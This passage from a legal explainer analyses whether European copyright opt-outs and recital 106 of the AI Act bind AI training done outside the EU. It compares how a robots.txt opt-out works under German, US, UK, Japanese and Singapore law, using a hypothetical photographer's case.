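The Commission is also considering new copyright legislation. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported in May that a targeted proposal could follow in early 2027. The Commission asked, among other things, whether rightholders have adequate access to information about training data. The first call for evidence drew 432 responses by 25 June, according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. Its questionnaire, the Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate part on AI licensing and copyright enforcement.

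GESAC (2026), which represents authors' societies, told the Commission that guidance, mediation and voluntary frameworks had proved insufficient and that new legislation was essential. The technology think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), opposes broad mandatory licensing for training data. It would focus on models that reproduce or replace protected works, and would support proportionate responses to gaps in transparency. The two organisations disagree about whether creators should be paid for training, but both positions allow for greater transparency. A stronger duty to disclose sources may therefore be easier to agree on than a new right to payment.

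Such a duty could make the voluntary answers about individual domains compulsory. This would help the photographer more than a longer public summary, because she wants to know about one website. Providers would need protection against millions of automated queries, and she would need some assurance that the answer also covers datasets the provider bought from others.

The Commission has been studying a register of opt-outs, an idea Creative Commons supports. A dated entry would prove when the photographer opted out, and a company that never checked the register would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know of her refusal. She would still need evidence that the company had copied the picture.

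Biga points out that a change to the TDM rules would have to go through the full EU legislative process, and the member states would then have to write it into national law. If the Commission makes its proposal in early 2027, rightholders will probably have to rely on the existing rules for several more years.

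## Does a European opt-out bind training done outside Europe?

Suppose the photographer with the harbour picture lives in Germany. Her robots.txt file blocks every AI crawler and her site sets the TDMRep value to 1, so most courts would probably accept that she has opted out. An American company's crawler still downloads the picture to a data centre in Virginia. The company trains an image generator on it in Oregon, then sells access to the finished model in the EU.

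EU copyright law probably gives a rightsholder no claim over the downloading of her work or the training if both took place in the United States, where Article 4 of the Copyright Directive does not apply. However, Recital 106 of the AI Act says that every provider that sells a model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever the training took place. Lawyers disagree about whether a recital can impose that duty.

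### Which country's law governs the copying?

Copyright is territorial. The photographer owns a German copyright in her picture, an American one, a Japanese one and so on, and each covers only acts in its own country. The EU has harmonised much of its members' copyright law, but their national copyrights remain separate.

The EU's Rome II regulation determines which law a member state's court applies to a cross-border dispute. For copyright, its Article 8 selects the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. Claiming protection for Germany would not help the photographer much, because German law would then apply, and only copying in Germany infringes the German right. If she claims protection for the United States instead, the court has to apply American law, which has no counterpart to Article 4.

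The table follows the picture through the company's work, with two possible later steps added.

| Step | Place | Law that applies | Does her Article 4 opt-out matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crawler stores the picture | Virginia | American | No |
| The company trains the model | Oregon | American | No |
| The company puts the finished model on a server in Frankfurt | Germany | German | Probably not; what matters is whether the model contains a copy |
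| The model produces a recognisable copy for a user in Munich | Germany | German | Probably not; a recognisable copy may infringe with or without an opt-out |
| The company downloads the picture again to a server in Dublin to train the next version | Ireland | Irish | Yes |

In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) discusses a similar case devised by Alexander Peukert, in which a company trains a model in Japan and releases it in Europe. He concludes that Japanese law governs the training, and that releasing the model in the EU later does not make Article 4 apply to it. The company therefore probably infringed no copyright by training the model, even if the same training would have been unlawful in Germany. Meta and Google supported the research project, but few copyright lawyers dispute the rule Quintais applies here.

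The photographer also needs a court that can hear her case. In *Hejduk* (2015), an Austrian photographer sued a German company in Austria, where her pictures were accessible on its website. The Court of Justice allowed the Austrian court to hear the claim, but only for the damage in Austria. Training abroad does not make pictures accessible in Germany, so it is uncertain whether it causes damage there that would give a German court jurisdiction.

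### When part of the work takes place in the EU

A company that trains its model in Oregon may still copy material in Europe. It may run some crawlers from Ireland, keep a backup of its dataset in the Netherlands, or hire a supplier that filters images in Poland. Each copy falls under the law of the country where it is made, so the opt-out matters for those made in the EU. Quintais warns providers that keeping every relevant step out of the EU would be difficult.

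The photographer would have difficulty proving where the copy was made. Her server log shows the crawler's network address, and an address registered to a data centre in Dublin would be useful evidence. But the log doesn't show where the crawler saved the file, which only the company knows.

It also matters which EU country the copy was in. The directive covers them all, but remedies still differ, as the IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* points out. Courts in some countries routinely grant copyright injunctions that apply in several European countries, while such orders are unknown elsewhere. A photographer who can prove copying in two member states therefore has a reason to compare their courts before she sues.

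### Does the finished model bring a copy into Europe?

The photographer would have a much better claim if the model itself contained her picture. The company would then make a new copy in Germany whenever it stored the model on a German server, wherever the training took place. Verfassungsblog considers it reasonable to argue that a model can be a copy under copyright law, because it may have memorised parts of its training data.

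The Munich court accepted this for song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. Its reasoning would help a songwriter whose lyrics a model had memorised during training in California, if the songwriter could connect the copy in the model to Germany. The photographer could not rely on it if the company's model had learned from her picture without memorising it.

In his opinion in Like Company's case, Szpunar examined whether EU law can protect rightholders against training carried out outside the EU, and he dealt with the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. Both discussions are in a part of the opinion he considered hypothetical, so the judgment may settle neither point.

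Szpunar concluded that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's use of articles in its answers without extending beyond the EU's territory. Treating answers differently from training is sensible, since Like Company complained about a service that answers questions in Hungarian about a Hungarian website. A company can move its training outside Europe, but serving European users still requires it to do something in Europe.

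Some scholars use this connection to argue that EU law should govern the training as well, since the copying is essential to a model that the company offers in the EU. Quintais rejects the argument because copying works and marketing a model are separate acts, governed by separate rules. He has the better case. Under the opposing view, a download that was lawful in Virginia could become unlawful a year later because the company opened a sales office in Berlin.

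TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* found Szpunar's questions at the March 2026 hearing problematic and raised a related concern. Training may be lawful in the country where it took place, while an answer infringes copyright in another. A court that did not analyse the two separately could penalise the training because the answer infringes.

### What recital 106 asks of providers

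Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act obliges providers to respect opt-outs but does not mention where training takes place. Recital 106 extends the duty to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the relevant copying occurred. Its stated purpose is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying "lower copyright standards".

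The economic argument for the recital is that, without it, EU law would put companies at a disadvantage for training in the EU. A French start-up that trains in Paris has to leave out the harbour picture and every other work whose owner has opted out, or pay for licences. Its American competitor could use all of them, if American law allows it, and sell the resulting model to the same French customers.

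Supporters compare the duty to respect opt-outs with product safety law. A toy maker in China must meet European safety standards for the toys it sells in Europe, and this is not usually seen as extending European law to China. Article 2 of the AI Act similarly covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. On this view, respecting opt-outs is a condition of entering the market.

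The comparison is imperfect because a safety standard concerns the toy itself, whereas an opt-out concerns how the model was made. Two models could work identically even if only one developer had respected opt-outs. But the EU sometimes regulates how imported products are made. For example, a 2024 regulation bans products made with forced labour from the EU market. However, the legislators put that ban in the regulation's articles.

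### Can a recital carry that weight?

Quintais bases his main objection on this difference. Recitals are not binding and cannot create duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and that law includes its own territorial limits. If a company copies the harbour picture only in Virginia, no rule of EU copyright law applies to the copy, so its policy has nothing to comply with. In his view, recital 106 therefore adds a new rule instead of explaining the existing one.

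This is a strong argument, but the wording of Article 53 allows a reply. Besides requiring a policy to comply with copyright law, it specifically requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs expressed under Article 4(3). The photographer expressed hers in Germany, as she was entitled to do. The article can be read as requiring providers to respect that opt-out wherever the crawler runs, in which case the recital clarifies an ambiguous sentence. This reading also gives the duty a purpose, because many of the largest providers train mainly outside the EU and would otherwise have to do little to comply.

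One argument against applying the rule worldwide is that the AI Act allows very large fines, and a company should be able to find out from the binding text how to avoid them. If the legislators wanted a rule with worldwide effect, they could have added half a sentence to Article 53. Courts tend to be cautious about punishing somebody based on a recital, so Quintais's reading may well prevail in a dispute over a fine, even though the legislators plainly intended the rule to apply worldwide.

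*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names training outside the EU as one of two unsettled points about the copyright policy. The other is which signals besides robots.txt count as machine-readable. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls the territorial problem an "extraterritorial gap" and reports Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

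### Does the AI Act export European copyright law?

The charge that the EU is exporting its law is partly fair. Recital 106 does not make the download in Virginia an infringement. As Quintais stresses, ignoring the recital would at most breach the AI Act, so the company would face a penalty from the EU but would not owe the photographer damages. An American company can also ignore every opt-out if it keeps its model out of Europe.

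Developers, however, usually train a large model once and sell it worldwide. A company that has to leave the harbour picture out of the European version will probably leave it out altogether, because training a separate one would be expensive. European opt-outs would then affect what American customers can buy, although Congress never adopted such a rule.

The objection is stronger for works with no connection to Europe. Suppose a photographer in Texas blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt and an American company copies her pictures in Oregon. Her robots.txt file looks like the German photographer's, and recital 106 does not limit the duty to European works. Read literally, the recital could require the company to respect her opt-out even though American law may permit the copying. The aim of fair competition supports this result too, because the French start-up would have to respect the same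 file if it copied her pictures in Paris. But it is hard to see why European copyright policy should govern an American company's copying of an American's pictures in the United States.

Quintais discusses a compromise in which the duty would apply only if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. This would protect the German photographer but not the Texan. It would also create a link to the EU, because the download would start from a European server.

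The compromise is difficult to apply to the many websites that use content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site's files on servers around the world and answer each visitor from a nearby one. The Virginia crawler may therefore get the harbour picture from a server in New York, even though the photographer rents her web space in Hamburg. A rule based on servers would make her protection depend on a technical arrangement that she may not know about. In *Wintersteiger*, a 2012 trade mark case, the Court of Justice also rejected a server of "uncertain location" as a basis for jurisdiction. It preferred a definite and identifiable place, so that the parties could foresee where they might be sued.

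### What a provider outside the EU risks

The most direct risk for the American company is that the AI Office reads Article 53 in light of recital 106, finds that the company's policy ignores opt-outs during training in Oregon, and seeks a fine. Quintais notes that the Office can also restrict a non-compliant model or have it withdrawn from the market. That would probably be a greater threat than the fine to a company with many European customers. The company could challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would then have to rule on how much weight the recital carries.

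He thinks it is unreasonable to penalise a company that followed the copyright law that applied to its training. The photographer cannot test that view in court herself, because the AI Act gives her no right to sue.

Signing the Code of Practice may increase the company's obligations. Quintais found that earlier drafts had mentioned recital 106 or suggested that signatories would respect opt-outs wherever they trained, but that the third draft no longer did so explicitly. He thought one could read that draft's measures either as a voluntary promise about crawling anywhere or as limited to acts in the EU. The final Code's robots.txt commitment depends on what a crawler is for and doesn't mention where it runs, so the worldwide reading seems more natural for that commitment. A signatory that obeyed robots.txt only in Europe would need to justify doing so.

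Developers also have a practical reason to follow European opt-outs everywhere. A developer running a crawler in Virginia cannot easily tell whether a site's owner is German, whether someone else owns the pictures, or whether it will one day sell the model in the EU. Obeying the site's robots.txt file takes less work than investigating all this. In researchers' tests, the best-known training crawlers stayed out of sites whose robots.txt files barred them, so a German opt-out often works in the United States without court enforcement.

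Training outside the EU reduces the copyright risk there but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining risk comes from copies on European servers, works the model has memorised, and infringing answers to European users. To rule it out, a company would have to check its suppliers as well as its own data centres. It would still have to comply with the law of the country where it trains, which may be less favourable than it hopes.

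### The United States

American law has no exception for text and data mining. Developers rely instead on fair use, a defence that a court assesses case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. An opt-out is not one of these factors, so the company could win or lose whether or not the photographer had opted out in a robots.txt file.

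The first US decisions on AI training came from federal trial courts in 2025, and they differed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge in California held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their books. He added that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

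That last argument might help the photographer, since an image generator can produce thousands of harbour pictures, but she would need evidence that they hurt the market for hers. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware court had already rejected the fair use defence of a company that used legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Quintais concludes that EU law offers developers more legal certainty than the law of countries with open-ended exceptions. A company in Europe can look up whether a work carries an opt-out, while one in the United States may have to wait years for a judge to weigh the four fair use factors.

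The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke American law by circumventing its robots.txt files. The law prohibits circumventing technical measures that effectively control access to a work. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim. He compared the file to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. The robots.txt standard supports his reasoning, because it states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use.

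The signal can still count as evidence. In *Field v. Google*, a 2006 case about stored copies of web pages in Google Search, a Nevada court found that an author had given Google an implied licence, partly because he knew of a tag that would have prevented the copies and chose not to use it. A company could hardly argue that a photographer had silently agreed to training if her robots.txt refused it. She could also use a log of the crawler reading the file to help prove that the company copied knowingly, which can increase the damages if the copying was unlawful.

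As a foreign author, the photographer can normally sue in the United States without first registering her picture at the Copyright Office. But unless she registered it in time, she cannot claim her lawyer's fees or statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work. If she lost only the fee for a single training licence, a lawsuit is no more realistic than it would be in Germany.

### The United Kingdom

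British law permits text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. A company that copied the harbour picture in London to train a commercial model would normally need permission, whether or not the photographer had opted out. Her robots.txt file adds little to this protection, though it would again help her rebut the argument that she had implicitly agreed to the copying.

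The hard cases concern training abroad, such as *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures selected from LAION's dataset. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom.

One of Getty's remaining claims did not depend on where the training took place. British copyright law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad can be one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Parliament thus addressed a question similar to recital 106's in binding law. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. In November 2025 the High Court agreed that the rule could cover something intangible, such as a model, but held that Stable Diffusion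 was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty received permission to appeal on this point.

One week later, the Munich court reached the opposite result about the lyrics in OpenAI's models. The two decisions conflict less than they seem, because GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could output the lyrics, whereas the London court found that Stable Diffusion's parameters did not contain the pictures. A photographer whose picture influenced a model without being memorised would probably lose in both courts.

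In December 2024, the British government proposed an exception like Article 4, with an opt-out for rightholders. In 2026 it dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. The existing licence requirement is better for creators than an opt-out when developers train in the United Kingdom. If developers train elsewhere, neither that requirement nor the proposed exception would help creators much.

British competition law has gone further than copyright in one respect. In 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority imposed conduct requirements on Google that cover attribution and grounding, but only in AI services "shown to UK end users", according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). The regulator avoided the dispute about foreign training by regulating what people in the United Kingdom see.

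### Japan and Singapore

*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) calls the EU's rule the opposite of Japan's. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use works for data analysis and similar purposes, including commercial AI training, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. The article has no opt-out. If the company had trained its model in Osaka, the photographer's TDMRep value would not have made the copying unlawful.

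The Japanese exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, getting around a robots.txt block on AI crawlers to train a model may fall outside the exception if there are signs that the site's owner plans to sell the material as a dataset for analysis. A picture agency that sells training data could use this argument, but a photographer who simply dislikes AI could not, because the guidance protects the market for the dataset and not her wish to refuse.

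Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 goes further. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes, if the user has lawful access to the work, and it voids contract terms that exclude this. A ban on data mining in the photographer's terms would therefore have no effect on copying in Singapore, and a TDMRep header to the same effect would probably not work either. A paywall would help, because somebody who gets around it does not have lawful access.

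The same robots.txt file therefore has a different legal effect in each country. The table covers the case where the file blocks all AI crawlers and a company copies an openly accessible picture to train a commercial model.

| Place of copying | Rule without an opt-out | Legal effect of the robots.txt file |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The company may copy | Binding if the court accepts it as a valid opt-out; the company then needs a licence |
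| United States | Depends on fair use | Evidence against an implied licence and of knowledge; does not decide fair use |
| United Kingdom | The company needs a licence | Little; mainly evidence against an implied licence |
| Japan | The company may copy unless this unreasonably prejudices the owner | Usually none; can matter if the owner plans to sell the data for analysis |
| Singapore | The company may copy if it has lawful access | None, as long as the file is only a request |

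### Would a ban on the finished model close the gap?

These differences give developers a reason to choose where they train. Biga argues against stricter EU rules on data mining, warning that capital in the technology sector moves easily and that strict rules will drive companies to more permissive countries. The same concern can also support recital 106, because a company gains less from moving its training to Singapore if it must still respect European opt-outs to sell its model in Europe.

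The European Parliament wants to remove any doubt that EU law governs the use of European content in AI training. Its report on copyright and generative AI calls for that law to apply "even when such training takes place outside the EU" and for models that do not comply to be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market". *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* describes this ban as a substitute for applying EU copyright law abroad, because the EU would control access to its market without regulating the foreign training itself.

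The proposal has no legal force, and the Commission had not started a legislative procedure to carry it out. It is also unclear whether such a ban would be compatible with the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. But a clear rule in the articles of a regulation would answer Quintais's main objection, that the current rule appears only in a recital.

Limiting the rule to European content would exempt the Texan photographer's pictures and the companies that use them, but somebody would have to decide whether a picture counts as European based on its author's nationality, the place of first publication or the location of the website. If the company in Oregon found the harbour picture on an American forum, without a name or a caption, it could not tell from the file that a photographer in Germany had taken it and refused its use.
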